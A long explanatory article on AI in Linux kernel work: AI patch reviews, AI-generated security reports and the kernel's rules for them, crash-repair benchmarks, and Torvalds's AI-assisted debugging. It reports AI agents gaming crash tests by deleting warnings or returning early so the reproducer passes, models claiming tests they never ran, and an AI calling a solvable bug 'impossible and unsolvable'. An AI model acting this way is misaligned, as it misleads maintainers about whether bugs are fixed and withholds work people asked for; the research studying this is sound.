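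The analysis used fixed text patterns to sort findings by subject, but didn't check whether they were correct. It tested two other explanations for the maintainers' irritation. One, that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs to different people, turned out to be wrong. In 16 subsystems, the scripts found only one pair of near-identical findings in separate reviews, and those concerned similar patches by the same author. Kicinski's complaint was about a different problem, new findings on each version of a patch.

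The other explanation, that Sashiko reported bugs to authors who hadn't created them, was partly right. About 9% of findings concerned faults already in the surrounding code. These findings appeared in 19% of reviews, where they took up more than a quarter of the text on average, and at least three quarters in a few cases.

An author in that position might send a three-line correction and receive a description of a race between two functions she has never read. The bug may well be real, and somebody should fix it, but it has nothing to do with whether her patch is good. A rule that she must respond would make her deal with it or explain why she won't. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, a mailing-list discussion from April, Gushchin (2026) described a plan to stop including such bugs in reviews. Sashiko would store them in a deduplicated database for the maintainers of the code concerned.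 He had yet to see how this would work in practice. Pratyush Yadav, another developer in the discussion, suggested at least setting them apart visually, so that people could quickly find the comments on the patch itself.

The analysis classified 72% of the findings as concerning the patch and another 12% as concerning how new code interacts with existing code. The interaction findings were the longest, at 103 words on average, and perhaps the most valuable. To make such a comment, a human reviewer has to know a function that the patch doesn't show, as with the band-aid patch for the USB device name.

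Requiring authors to respond to reviews moves work from the maintainer to the author, which seems reasonable as long as the author can tell a true finding from a false one. Experienced authors usually can. The developer who commented on LWN had often learned something from refuting false positives, but could see why people in a hurry would consider it purely a waste of time. A beginner, though, may simply do what the review suggests. Kicinski had seen AI reviews send submitters "down the wrong path", and the maintainer then has to talk the author out of an unnecessary change.

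### How each subsystem uses the reviews

The kernel has no project-wide rule on what to do with a Sashiko review. At first the reviews appeared only on a website, where authors and maintainers could look them up or ignore them. Gushchin then planned to email them to subsystems that asked for it. A subsystem could choose to send them to the author alone, to its maintainers, to volunteers, or to the whole mailing list.

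Whoever receives a review has to sort the useful findings from the noise. If only the author gets it, she can correct real mistakes before a maintainer reads the patch, but no one else will notice if she ignores a serious warning. Volunteers or maintainers can screen the reviews sent to them, but this takes time. On a public list, everyone can see the findings and the replies, but also gets the noise. More than 70 lists had opted in to email by November 2026, according to Mitchell, and more than 1,500 developers had replied to reviews. Gushchin's team used the replies to improve the prompts and the verification stages.

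Maintainers can also ask for a more cautious reviewer. Gushchin found it easy to make Sashiko more conservative or more inventive, but fewer false alarms meant fewer bugs found. In his experience, the solution was a better model, and moving from Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro had brought a big improvement. Some developers objected to the system on principle rather than because of its error rate, and it became the focus of a wider dispute in July, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*.

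### What happened to patches after review

Google has also tracked 21,500 commits after they entered mainline. Mitchell reports that 0.9% of those with a clean Sashiko review needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, compared with 7.6% of those that maintainers merged despite a critical warning. These figures give some support to Torvalds's statement that Sashiko can increase the trust in a patch.

Heeding the warnings might not remove the difference, because large and complicated patches attract more warnings and would contain more bugs in any case. The 7.6% also doesn't mean that more than nine out of ten critical warnings are wrong. When a warning is plainly right, the author usually fixes the patch before the merge, so it isn't counted in this group. In most of the remaining cases, somebody looked at the warning and decided to go ahead. Some of those patches may also contain bugs that take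 longer than 60 days to surface.

Fewer bugs seem to be getting through. The share of commits that needed an early follow-up fix fell from the earlier average of 3.4% to 2.8% in Linux 7.1 and 2.2% in Linux 7.2. If Sashiko had detected 53% of bugs and patch authors had fixed them all, the share would have dropped to about 1.6%, so Sashiko could in principle explain the whole decline. Google does not claim that it does, since other factors affect the trend. One may be the many trivial fixes that Torvalds complained about in May. Small fixes are less likely to need correcting, so more of them would lower the percentage even if reviewing had not improved.

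### Who pays for the reviews

Gemini 4 Carbon costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to O'Shei. At those prices, a review the size of the one in March would cost about $3.60, nearly all of it for reading. Google takes 95% off for text that the model has recently processed. If that discount applied to nine tenths of the reading, the review would cost about 55 cents.

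At 1,200 reviews a day, this comes to between $240,000 and $1.6 million a year. This estimate extrapolates from a single review, and Google presumably pays less than its customers do. Either amount is small for Google or Meta but large for a volunteer project. Anyone can run a private copy, but they must pay for the model and send it their code. A company may not want to send the code for a driver for unreleased hardware.

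In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) pointed out that Sashiko's open-source code depends on a proprietary model and on a donor's continued generosity. He recalled that Google once gave kernel developers free phones and that they now buy their own. He hoped the community would still be able to do without the free reviews when they ended. At least one developer was already looking for a way to reduce the dependence. In a thread started by irogers on the kernel developers' social network, the developer described trying Sashiko's benchmark with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download and run on their own machines.

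## AI-generated bug reports and the rules made to handle them

A bug report about old code comes unexpectedly, whereas a Sashiko review goes to someone who has just written the code and expects comments on it. If the sender of a bug report thinks an attacker could exploit the bug, they often send it to the kernel's private security list, where a small group of developers checks each report, finds the maintainers of the code and helps them fix it. Keeping the discussion private gives them time to do this before attackers learn of the bug.

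### From a few reports a week to several a day

The first AI reports were mostly worthless. Kroah-Hartman, who has served on the security team since 2005, complained on the kernel developers' social network that several a week were "totally false" because the tool could not parse C. The senders had not tested the changes they proposed. In a March 2026 interview, The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026), he recalled that he had still found this "kind of funny" and not very worrying. The kernel has many maintainers to share such work.

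"Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said. Reports to the kernel and other open-source projects had become real. He had tried a model and got back 60 problems, each with a fix. About a third were wrong, which left around 40 worth having.

In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Willy Tarreau, who also works on the security list, said it had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year that had risen to perhaps ten a week, and he attributed the whole increase to AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help. These are one person's rough figures, but their imprecision matters little because the increase is so large. The new rate of 35 to 70 reports a week is more than 11 times the rate of two years earlier.

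The number of false reports may not have fallen as quality improved. If a quarter of the reports in early 2026 were wrong, the list was receiving 9 to 18 false ones a week, more than in the year of slop. So Torvalds's complaint in Mumbai about the burden of false reports is compatible with Tarreau's statement that most reports were correct.

In the announcement of a July keynote, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that networking was "taking the brunt" of the flood of reports, and he put the word "security" in quotation marks when he described them. Tarreau hoped that the reports were clearing a long backlog, since people seemed to be reporting bugs faster than they wrote new ones. An LWN reader, rgmoore, replied in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that this would work only if new code got the same scrutiny before it was merged.

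### Why several people find the same bug

Tarreau also said that every day two people would report the same bug, which had "never happened before." On 30 April, Kroah-Hartman wrote on a security mailing list that different groups were reporting the same kernel bug within the few days it took to merge a fix (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant, had argued that any LLM will give a similar answer to anyone who asks a similar question.

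The kernel has about 40 million lines of code. Researchers who searched it by hand followed their own methods and hunches, and seldom looked at the same function in the same week. People who use LLMs choose from a few leading models, and many of them use similar prompts. A prompt in Kroah-Hartman's slides, also titled *LLMs and the kernel security process*, tells the model that it is playing in a hacking contest and should find a vulnerability and write up the most serious one. Asking for the most serious one probably makes duplicates more likely, because it steers everyone who scans the same file towards the same bug.

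Suppose ten people scan one driver with the same model in the same week, and each has a 20% chance of finding a certain bug. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them finds it and a 62% chance that at least two do. So if anyone reports the bug, there is about a 70% chance that someone else will too.

Torvalds raised the problem on 17 May 2026, when he announced the fourth release candidate of Linux 7.1. In the message, reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026), he wrote that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". The people on the list spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the bug a week or a month before. He added, in a passage reposted on libretechni.ca, that a private list makes duplication worse because the reporters can't see each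 other's reports.

### What a report costs each side

Kroah-Hartman's slides describe an unnamed person who scanned 200 targets in three days with $10,000 worth of tokens and produced 108 verified critical findings. That is $50 per target and about $93 per finding. Someone who scans a single driver and skips the verification pays far less, perhaps nothing beyond an existing subscription. That person loses nothing if the report is wrong, but the maintainer may need hours to rule the bug out.

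Even correct reports and duplicates take time. If each one takes an hour to read, check and forward, five to ten a day add up to a full-time job. The security team seems to agree, because the slides mention funding for a full-time developer to help with the list.

At a conference in May, Torvalds also described people who send a "drive-by" bug report and don't answer when a maintainer asks for more information, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*. He thought this could burn out small teams and solo maintainers. Corbet had a similar experience with patches. A newcomer sent a large amount of machine-generated documentation for memory management, then didn't answer reviewers' pointed questions. Corbet remarked that, in the past, someone who had written that many pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them.

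### The rules of May 2026

The project had already tightened its instructions once, shortly before the release of Linux 7.0. Many AI reports lacked usable details, and getting those details took several rounds of email, as daily.dev's *Linux 7.0-rc7 adding more documentation for AI tools to send better security* explains. On 26 April, Tarreau (2026) posted *Documentation*, a series of patches to the project's guide for reporting security bugs. The first patch told reporters to stop copying the security team on everything. Torvalds merged the finished rules on 15 May (Larabel, 2026, *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*), two days before his complaint.

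The most unusual rule came late, on 8 May, when Tarreau added a paragraph in an exchange with Kroah-Hartman (2026) to meet his concerns. Under it, anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI "must treat it as public". The usual case for secrecy depends on attackers not knowing about the bug yet. But if several researchers find it on the same day, an attacker with the same tools may well have found it too, and secrecy then mainly delays the people who could fix it.

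Reporters should still leave the reproducer out of the public report and mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. This probably protects users less than it once did, since an attacker can ask an LLM to write a reproducer from the report. It still keeps a ready-made attack away from people who would not take that trouble.

The full guide, Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, is slightly inconsistent about where to send a report. One passage is written as if the report will go to a public list. Under the instructions for AI assistants, however, only the patch goes to the list, and the report and reproducer go only to the maintainers.

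According to the guide, most reports to the security team concern ordinary bugs, because the senders don't know the kernel's threat model, which describes the attacks the kernel should withstand. A bug that lets any user take control of the network settings belongs on the security list. A crash that only an administrator can trigger gains an attacker little, because an administrator can already switch the machine off. LLMs often miss this difference and invent theoretical consequences, so Tarreau asks reporters to stick to facts they can verify.

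He also asks for short reports in plain text, with the important facts first. The reporter should have the tool write a reproducer and a fix, and should test both. Anyone who contacts the team must be available to explain the finding and run further tests, and the team may abandon a report if the sender doesn't respond. In the version of 3 May, Tarreau wrote that reports usually met the project's standards when their senders had checked both the bug and the fix.

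Maintainers also reduced the amount of code that people could report bugs in. TechSpot (2026) reports that they deleted a batch of old drivers and the entire subsystem for ISDN, a digital telephone technology that few people still use. The deleted code contained dozens of known vulnerabilities. Tarreau's rules follow similar reasoning. If nobody has touched a file for more than a year and only one person maintains it, it probably has hardly any users, and an unimportant bug in it isn't worth the maintainer's time.

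### The procedure for AI assistants

Reporters should have their AI assistant read the rules too. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, covers licensing and disclosure and gives a nine-step procedure for finding and fixing bugs. Suppose a student asks an assistant to examine the USB driver from the earlier example, in which `show_name()` and `save_name()` copy a name into a 64-byte space without checking the name's length.

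The assistant must first read all of the process documentation, not just passages found by keyword. Before searching for bugs, it records the exact commit so that a maintainer can look at the same code. If it suspects `show_name()`, it must try to write a reproducer, perhaps a simulated USB device that sends a 200-byte name. A crash shows that the bug is real. If the assistant finds that another function already rejects long names, it must stop, so no maintainer spends time on a false report. This check would have stopped many of the early false reports.

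The next step, writing a fix, is "not optional". The assistant should preferably write it in the same session, while the analysis of the driver is still in the model's context. It then builds the kernel and runs the reproducer again, or repeats the complete analysis. If the bug is still there, the assistant drops the fix and tries another. A fix must not cause new compiler warnings, and it must pass `checkpatch.pl`, a script that looks for common mistakes in patches.

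The assistant commits the working fix with an explanation and a Fixes tag. It leaves out the Signed-off-by line, which the student has to add herself. Another script, `get_maintainer.pl`, supplies the names of the maintainers and mailing lists.

The assistant must then state what it could not do. If the simulated device didn't work and the student doesn't own a real one, the report must say that nobody has tested the fix. An LLM can describe an untested fix as fluently as a tested one, so without this statement the maintainer might assume someone tested it. The assistant might also claim to have run a test it never ran. One of Kroah-Hartman's slides has the heading "The bots lie". A working reproducer is better evidence because the maintainer can run it.

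Finally, the assistant compares the bug with the threat model and gives the student its verdict to review. The assistant "must never send anything itself". The student decides whether to send the report and answers the maintainers' questions, so she needs to understand the bug.

Nobody can force a careless sender to follow this procedure, as Torvalds had pointed out in his argument with Stoakes about slop. But it helps well-meaning people who don't know what maintainers need. It also gives maintainers a published reason to ignore careless senders, which may be more useful.

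### Can a model that finds a bug also fix it?

According to the procedure, an assistant that can find a bug can also fix it, except in a few very rare cases. In *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Kroah-Hartman quotes Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, as saying much the same: "If AI can find vulnerabilities, it can fix them." Torvalds was much more doubtful in Mumbai, where he said that LLMs were not yet good enough for kernel fixes and complained about band-aid patches.

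The difference may come partly from the patches Torvalds was judging. Many of the people who sent them had probably asked an AI for a fix once and tested nothing. The procedure describes an assistant that can build the kernel, run a test and start again, which should do better.

But the band-aid patch in `show_name()` meets the requirements even though `save_name()` still has the same fault. The patch stops the reported crash, causes no warnings and would probably pass `checkpatch.pl`. Repeating the complete analysis might reveal the remaining fault, but the procedure accepts the reproducer alone as proof. Searching for the faulty commit to name in the Fixes tag might also reveal it, by leading to `receive_name()`, which stored the name without checking it.

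A model that makes an error about a lock when finding a bug will probably repeat the error if it writes the fix in the same session. The networking subsystem therefore uses several models to check each other's findings.

Kroah-Hartman's figures support Torvalds's caution. About a third of his results were wrong in March, and in slides from July or later he put the error rate of the "best" models at a quarter. In August, he wrote that at least a third of the results from even the best tools were "flat out wrong or harmful". These numbers are rough and don't separate false reports from bad fixes, so they can't show whether the models improved over those months. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that failures are very rare.

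Asking for a fix makes sense even if the claim is too strong. A wrong patch can still show the maintainer what the reporter thinks caused the bug, which is partly why the guide to security bugs recommends proposing a fix. This depends on the reporter understanding the bug, as does Torvalds's similar request in Mumbai.

Tarreau gave another reason in his rules: "Many AI tools are actually better at writing code than evaluating it." Taken literally, this reverses the ranking that Developpez.com attributed to Torvalds. But Tarreau was dealing with reports that exaggerated the danger of a bug, while Torvalds had praised comments on new patches. An LLM could be good at noticing a missing check but poor at judging how much the check matters.

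### Kroah-Hartman's "clanker"

Kroah-Hartman himself uses AI to look for bugs. In April 2026, he was running what It's FOSS took to be an AI-assisted fuzzing tool. A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of unusual or malformed input until something goes wrong. An input that crashes the kernel can serve as a reproducer, which leaves less doubt that the bug is real, though somebody still has to find the cause.

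Greg Kroah-Hartman kept the resulting work in a branch of his source tree called "clanker", a slang insult for robots. He first tested ksmbd, a file server inside the kernel, and related code for SMB, the protocol Windows uses to share files. Slashdot's *Greg Kroah-Hartman Tests New 'Clanker T1000' Fuzzing Tool for Linux Patches* (2026) reports that he sent the maintainers three patches with the warning, "They pass my very limited testing here". The patches were short and came from a colleague who was honest about his testing and could answer questions. Someone without his experience could run the same tool and send the maintainers every crash with the model's first explanation.

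By August, other contributors were sending patches with the same label, according to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux, Greg Kroah-Hartman Draws a*. That month Kroah-Hartman also began to reject LLM-generated patches in drivers/staging, the part of the kernel where newcomers learn how development works. A beginner learns little from passing on a model's patch and usually can't tell whether it is among the third that are wrong. Kroah-Hartman makes an exception for security fixes that the sender has tested on the actual hardware.

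### The same flood at curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with a much smaller team than the kernel's. He stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of AI-generated junk, but volume doubled again after the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March 2026. By then the reports were good, and daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15 to 16%. In May, Willison's *The pressure* (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team took no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

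Stenberg's latest account, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, is more precise than anything the kernel's security team has published. On 5 November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

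41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. This fits Tarreau's experience that LLMs are worse at judging a bug's importance than at finding it. It also suggests the error rate can be well below Kroah-Hartman's figure of a quarter, at least when the company behind the model runs the search and supplies reproducers. curl may be an easier case, since testing it seldom requires special hardware.

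Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg published his account. He says slop reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that a high volume of good reports is much harder to deal with.

Since 26 October, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public too, partly so that more people can help. It keeps reports of high or critical severity private, whereas the kernel's rule depends on how someone found the bug. Stenberg says that every vulnerability report curl has received in recent months involved AI to some extent. If the same becomes true of the kernel, almost no reports will stay private under its rule, however dangerous the bug.

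## Experiments in which AI repairs kernel crashes

Kroah-Hartman's error rates combine false bug reports with bad fixes. Several research groups have tested only how well AI fixes bugs, using real crashes that kernel developers later repaired. These bugs are known to exist, and the researchers can compare an AI's patch with the one that entered the kernel.

### How a crash-repair test works

The crashes come from syzbot, a Google service that continuously tests the kernel. Its fuzzer, syzkaller, generates short programs of system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things like open a file or send data. When one of these programs crashes the kernel or triggers a built-in warning, syzbot reports it to the developers. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues counted more than 13,500 bugs reported since 2017 in *Syzbot BoF (2025)*.

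A crash report lists the functions that were running when the kernel crashed but doesn't explain what went wrong. The researchers give an LLM this report and the kernel's source code. In most recent studies the LLM works as an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands over many steps. When it submits a patch, the researchers rebuild the kernel with the patch and rerun the reproducer. The patch passes if the kernel doesn't crash.

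In the experiments Huang, Mathai and colleagues reported in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), building and testing one patch took about 20 minutes. For the final score, they ran each reproducer 25 times because some crashes happen only when two functions run in a particular order. The last five runs still exposed a crash in about 1% of the patches.

### From two crashes in 279 to three in four

In 2024, LLMs could repair almost no kernel crashes. *KGym* (2024) introduced a set of 279 crashes, and the best model stopped two of them (0.72%). When the researchers told it which files the developers had changed, it stopped 15. The models in these tests worked from a single prompt.

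*kAgent* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, first called CrashFixer, that many of the same researchers built next. The agent writes down a hypothesis about the cause before it changes any code. It then drafts several patches, discards those that don't compile, and tests the one that best fits the hypothesis. If that patch fails, the agent uses the failure to revise its hypothesis. Given the right file, it stopped about 44% of the 279 crashes with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised that to about 65%.

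In *Code Researcher* (2025), Singh, Joel and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent that also searches the kernel's past commits. They first checked the 279 crashes and dropped 79, including 43 in which the kernel still crashed with the developers' own fix applied. Their agent stopped 48% of the remaining 200 crashes with GPT-4o, and 58% when a second model, o1, wrote the patch. SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, stopped 31.5% with GPT-4o. It opened between one and two files per attempt, compared with about ten for Code Researcher.

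| Study | Crashes | Model | Told which files to change? | Crashes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KGym* | 279 | best of those tested | no | 0.7% |
| *KGym* | 279 | best of those tested | yes | 5.4% |
| Mathai and colleagues | 279 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 54.5% |
| Mathai and colleagues | 279 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 65% |
| Singh and colleagues | 200 | GPT-4o and o1 | no | 58% |
| Huang and colleagues | 534 | Gemini 3 Pro | no | 70% |
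| Huang and colleagues | 534 | Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 74% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, since the studies used different crashes and allowed different numbers of attempts. On 143 verified crashes, for instance, *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports lower rates of 38% to 43% for individual models, and 69% for the models combined. Still, the overall improvement is far too large for such differences to explain.

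The 2024 and 2025 results no longer reflect what LLMs can do. They may also overstate what the models of the time could do, because some of the 279 fixes date back to 2018 and could have been in the training data. Huang and colleagues therefore collected 534 newer crashes, which developers had fixed between June 2024 and December 2025. The benchmark's web page, DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026), lists its last update as February 2026.

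### A patch that only removes a warning

All these rates measure how often a patch stops the crash. A maintainer would want to know much more before accepting a patch, above all whether it fixes the cause.

Mathai and colleagues describe a patch that passes the test without doing so. It concerns a warning in the kernel's code for connection timeouts, and the version below is simplified, with illustrative protocol names. A function looks up the timeouts for a network protocol. It knows about TCP and UDP, and its programmer added a warning in case anyone ever asked for another one. A test program then asks for UDP-Lite, a variant of UDP, and syzbot reports the warning. The AI's patch deletes the line with the minus sign:

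```
 switch (protocol) {
 case TCP:
     timeouts = tcp_timeouts;
     break;
 case UDP:
     timeouts = udp_timeouts;
     break;
 default:
-    WARN_ON_ONCE(1);
     return -EOPNOTSUPP;
 }
```

When the researchers rerun the reproducer, the function returns an error without a warning, and the patch passes. But a program that needs the UDP-Lite timeouts still can't get them. If the function lacks other protocols too, the developers will no longer find out from a warning. The developer's fix adds the missing case:

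```
 case UDP:
+case UDPLITE:
     timeouts = udp_timeouts;
     break;
```

The reproducer gives the same result for both patches. To see the difference, a reviewer has to know that the kernel is supposed to support UDP-Lite here, which is in neither the crash report nor the reproducer. Torvalds called this kind of patch a band-aid.

In a run on 111 of the shorter cases, the agent produced patches that passed the test for 79 crashes (71%). Mathai and colleagues compared these 79 patches with the developers' fixes by hand. They judged 26 (33%) equivalent. Another 12 (15%) addressed the right cause but differed in some way that mattered, for example by adding unnecessary code. The remaining 41 (52%) stopped the crash by removing or changing something the kernel was meant to do. The agent therefore produced a fix equivalent to the developers' for 23% of the 111 crashes.

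### Why more testing didn't produce better fixes

Huang and colleagues had too many patches to compare by hand, so they used an LLM to judge whether each one had the same structure and logic as the developer's. Its judgments agreed with earlier manual ones in about 90% of cases. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the developer's fix for 20% of the crashes, and Gemini 3 Pro for 15%.

Of the 534 crashes, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped about 396 and matched the developers' fixes on about 106. Some of the other 290 patches must be good too, because a bug can have more than one correct fix. In a driver for Wacom drawing tablets, for example, a device could report a packet length of zero and cause an error later. The developers proposed rejecting the zero in one function, and kAgent rejected it in a second function that the first one calls. Mathai and colleagues accepted kAgent's version, but a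 strict structural comparison might count it as a mismatch. The share of crashes with a valid patch is therefore between 20% and 74%. If the proportions from the manual comparison applied, it would be about 36%, even counting patches that needed more work.

In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro could build the kernel and run the reproducer while it worked, then try again if the crash was still there. This raised the share of crashes it stopped from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches that matched the developers' rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. So the model mostly used the test to find other ways to stop the crash. Some patches returned from a function early so that the kernel never reached the failing line. Others replaced a bad value with a valid one and let the kernel continue.

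This is a problem for the kernel's procedure for AI assistants, under which a successful rerun counts as proof that a fix works. A rerun is still useful because it exposes patches that don't even stop the crash, but it can't replace a reviewer who understands the code.

When told which files to change, Gemini 3 Pro stopped fewer crashes (69% instead of 75%) but matched the developers' fixes slightly more often (17% instead of 15%). Without the hint, it probably stopped some of the additional crashes by suppressing them in files that didn't need changing.

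Given ten attempts per crash, Gemini 3 Pro produced at least one patch that stopped the crash in 90% of cases, and at least one that matched the developer's fix in about 30%. A maintainer would still have to work out which of several passing patches for the same bug, if any, was right.

Seeing some of the fixes in training may have helped Gemini 3 Pro slightly. Averaged over ten attempts, it matched 16.7% of fixes from before the end of its training data and 13.6% of later ones. The three-point gap could be due to chance, since the older group had only 218 crashes and the newer one 316.

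### Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6 on 80 hard crashes

The newest models in a published comparison did much worse, but on a much harder test. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) chose 80 crashes for which the developers had revised their first fix before it was accepted. They tried thirteen set-ups, including agents based on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6. Two LLMs judged whether each patch repaired the same cause as the accepted fix, and two of the researchers settled disagreements.

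Claude Fable 5 repaired three of the 80 crashes and Codex 5.6 repaired four. The best set-up, which used the CrashFixer method, repaired five, but a difference of one or two crashes is too small to show that one set-up is better than another. The judges rated another 19 of Claude Fable 5's patches and 17 of Codex 5.6's as partial repairs.

These agents usually found the right part of the kernel. Claude Fable 5 changed at least one of the correct files in 62% of cases, and Codex 5.6 in 64%. Simpler set-ups that were given the names of the correct files repaired none of the 80 crashes, and those that were also given the function names repaired two. So for hard crashes, knowing what the code should do is a bigger obstacle than finding where to edit it.

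Bai and colleagues deliberately chose 80 crashes for which the human authors' first patches hadn't been acceptable either, so their results don't show that LLMs got worse between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Sashiko's test on known bugs has a similar selection bias. Bai and colleagues also couldn't let the agents rebuild the kernel and rerun the reproducer, but this matters less than the selection. It probably prevented some repairs, though the experiment with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that rebuilding and rerunning would mainly have helped the agents pass a crash test.

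Neither study includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which did best in Sashiko's test and may repair crashes better as well.

Most syzbot bugs are easier than these 80. Bai and colleagues examined 6,946 bugs that developers had fixed and found that the typical fix changed five lines in a single file. Where they could reconstruct the sequence of patches, 21% of fixes had needed at least two versions. However, 27% of the bugs had no reproducer, so the usual crash-repair test can't include them and an AI would have no quick way to check a fix. Many of these bugs are data races, in which two functions use the same memory at the same time without coordinating.

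### What reviewers ask for

In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai and Zhang (2026) studied 1,600 steps from one version of a syzbot fix to the next to find out why first patches fail. They sorted the reviewers' comments by keyword, so the percentages are rough. Reviewers commented on correctness in 42% of the steps and on the commit message in 40%. They raised possible races in 29% and thought the fix was incomplete in 27%. A crash test checks only part of a patch's correctness and does not check its commit message.

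The location of a kernel crash can also mislead whoever writes the fix. Only 3% of the accepted fixes changed the function where the crash appeared, although 78% changed the same file. In one case, syzbot reported a warning in kcov, which records the parts of the kernel that a test has reached. The fault was in the code for NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. That code started a kcov recording and, on one path, left a loop without stopping the recording. Adding one line there fixed the bug. An agent that looked only at kcov might well have removed the warning instead.

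Short fixes can be hard to find, too. A warning in HFS+, a file system from Apple, led to five versions of a patch and 32 review messages over 1,166 days. The first version changed 76 lines in three files, and the accepted one used two lines to set two missing values. An LLM's speed at writing code matters little in a case like this, where the hard part is finding the fix.

Bai and Zhang gave a Claude agent some of this history. Their system, PatchAdvisor, looks up similar past bugs and the objections reviewers raised to the first fixes. A small model trained on past reviews predicts reviewers' likely objections to the new fix. Given only the crash report and the developer's first patch, the agent fixed one of six recent bugs. It fixed four with the past cases, five with the best version of the small model, and three with another version. Six bugs are too few to establish much, but the result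 fits the idea behind Chris Mason's review prompts.

### syzbot's own AI patches

None of these experiments involved asking maintainers whether they would merge the patches. Google's syzbot team has begun asking them. According to its announcement, *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server*, the team has given syzbot an AI system that can browse and edit the kernel source, build kernels and run reproducers. The system's jobs include writing fixes.

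*Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) describes how the AI's patches are reviewed. Each patch first goes to a separate mailing list, where human reviewers can reject it, ask questions or request changes in ordinary language. The AI answers and sends new versions. If a reviewer approves a patch, syzbot adds that person's Signed-off-by line and sends the patch to the public kernel lists for normal review.

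By early August 2026, maintainers had merged nine of these patches and approved four more, and many others were still under discussion. Nogikh calls the system a proof of concept and doesn't say how many patches it wrote or how many the reviewers rejected, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The merged patches show that AI can write kernel fixes that maintainers accept, at least when people select and correct them first, but there are very few of them compared with the roughly 1,500 new findings syzbot reports each year.

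More AI-drafted patches could be useful. Bai and colleagues found that, on average, about half the time between a bug's first crash and syzbot's confirmation of the fix passed before anyone posted a patch. A good draft could shorten that wait, and even a flawed one might get somebody to look at the bug. But a bad draft would add work for the maintainers whose lack of time probably causes much of the delay.

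Some developers doubt that all these bugs deserve a fix. In a mailing-list discussion in July 2026, Theodore Tso suggested improving syzbot so that developers could be more selective about which bugs to fix. Tetsuo Handa replied that a minor bug in one module can keep syzbot from discovering a critical one in another. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments: some of Gemini 3 Pro's patches removed the original crash, but the reproducer then kept running and triggered an older bug elsewhere in the kernel.

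## Torvalds's own AI-assisted patches

Torvalds first programmed with AI on AudioNoise, his hobby project for the winter of 2025–26. He uses the winter holidays to get away from the kernel, and the year before he had spent them building guitar pedals, according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *Linus Torvalds*. AudioNoise produces similar effects in software, and he left its Python visualiser to Google's Antigravity.

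The project's README file, which Willison quotes in *9 posts tagged “linus-torvalds”*, explains why Torvalds used Antigravity. He knew even less about Python than about analog filters, and he used to search the web for examples and imitate them. He then "cut out the middle-man -- me" and had Antigravity do it, so the AI wrote the part he was least able to review. A few months later, he used AI on kernel code, which he could judge for himself.

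### A login screen that kept restarting

In August 2026, Torvalds tracked down a bug in Xe, the kernel's driver for recent Intel graphics hardware. On computers with a Battlemage G21 card, GDM, the program that shows the login screen, kept restarting. Prakash (2026), in *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*, counts 24 debug patches and 18 boots in the search. A debug patch makes the kernel print information such as the addresses it has calculated, so that someone can rule out explanations one at a time before writing a fix.

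Torvalds called it "a debug session from hell" and credited the AI with much of the drudgery. It wrote the debugging code and analysed the output. But several times it responded that the problem was "impossible and unsolvable" and that they should just write a report. Each time, he refused and pushed it to continue, and it did. He suspected that the people who trained such models "may not be quite as stubborn as I am".

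The bug turned out to be in one line. Part of the graphics card's memory holds data about how the card has compressed the rest, and programs must not use that part. The driver calculates where it begins and rounds the result to a multiple of 128 KB. In simplified form, the fix is:

```
-    offset = round_up(offset, SZ_128K);
+    offset = round_down(offset, SZ_128K);
```

If the reserved part begins at 1,000 KB, the nearest multiples of 128 KB are 896 KB and 1,024 KB. If the driver rounds up, it treats everything below 1,024 KB as free and allocates 24 KB that the card needs. Rounding down wastes 104 KB, which hardly matters on a card with gigabytes of memory.

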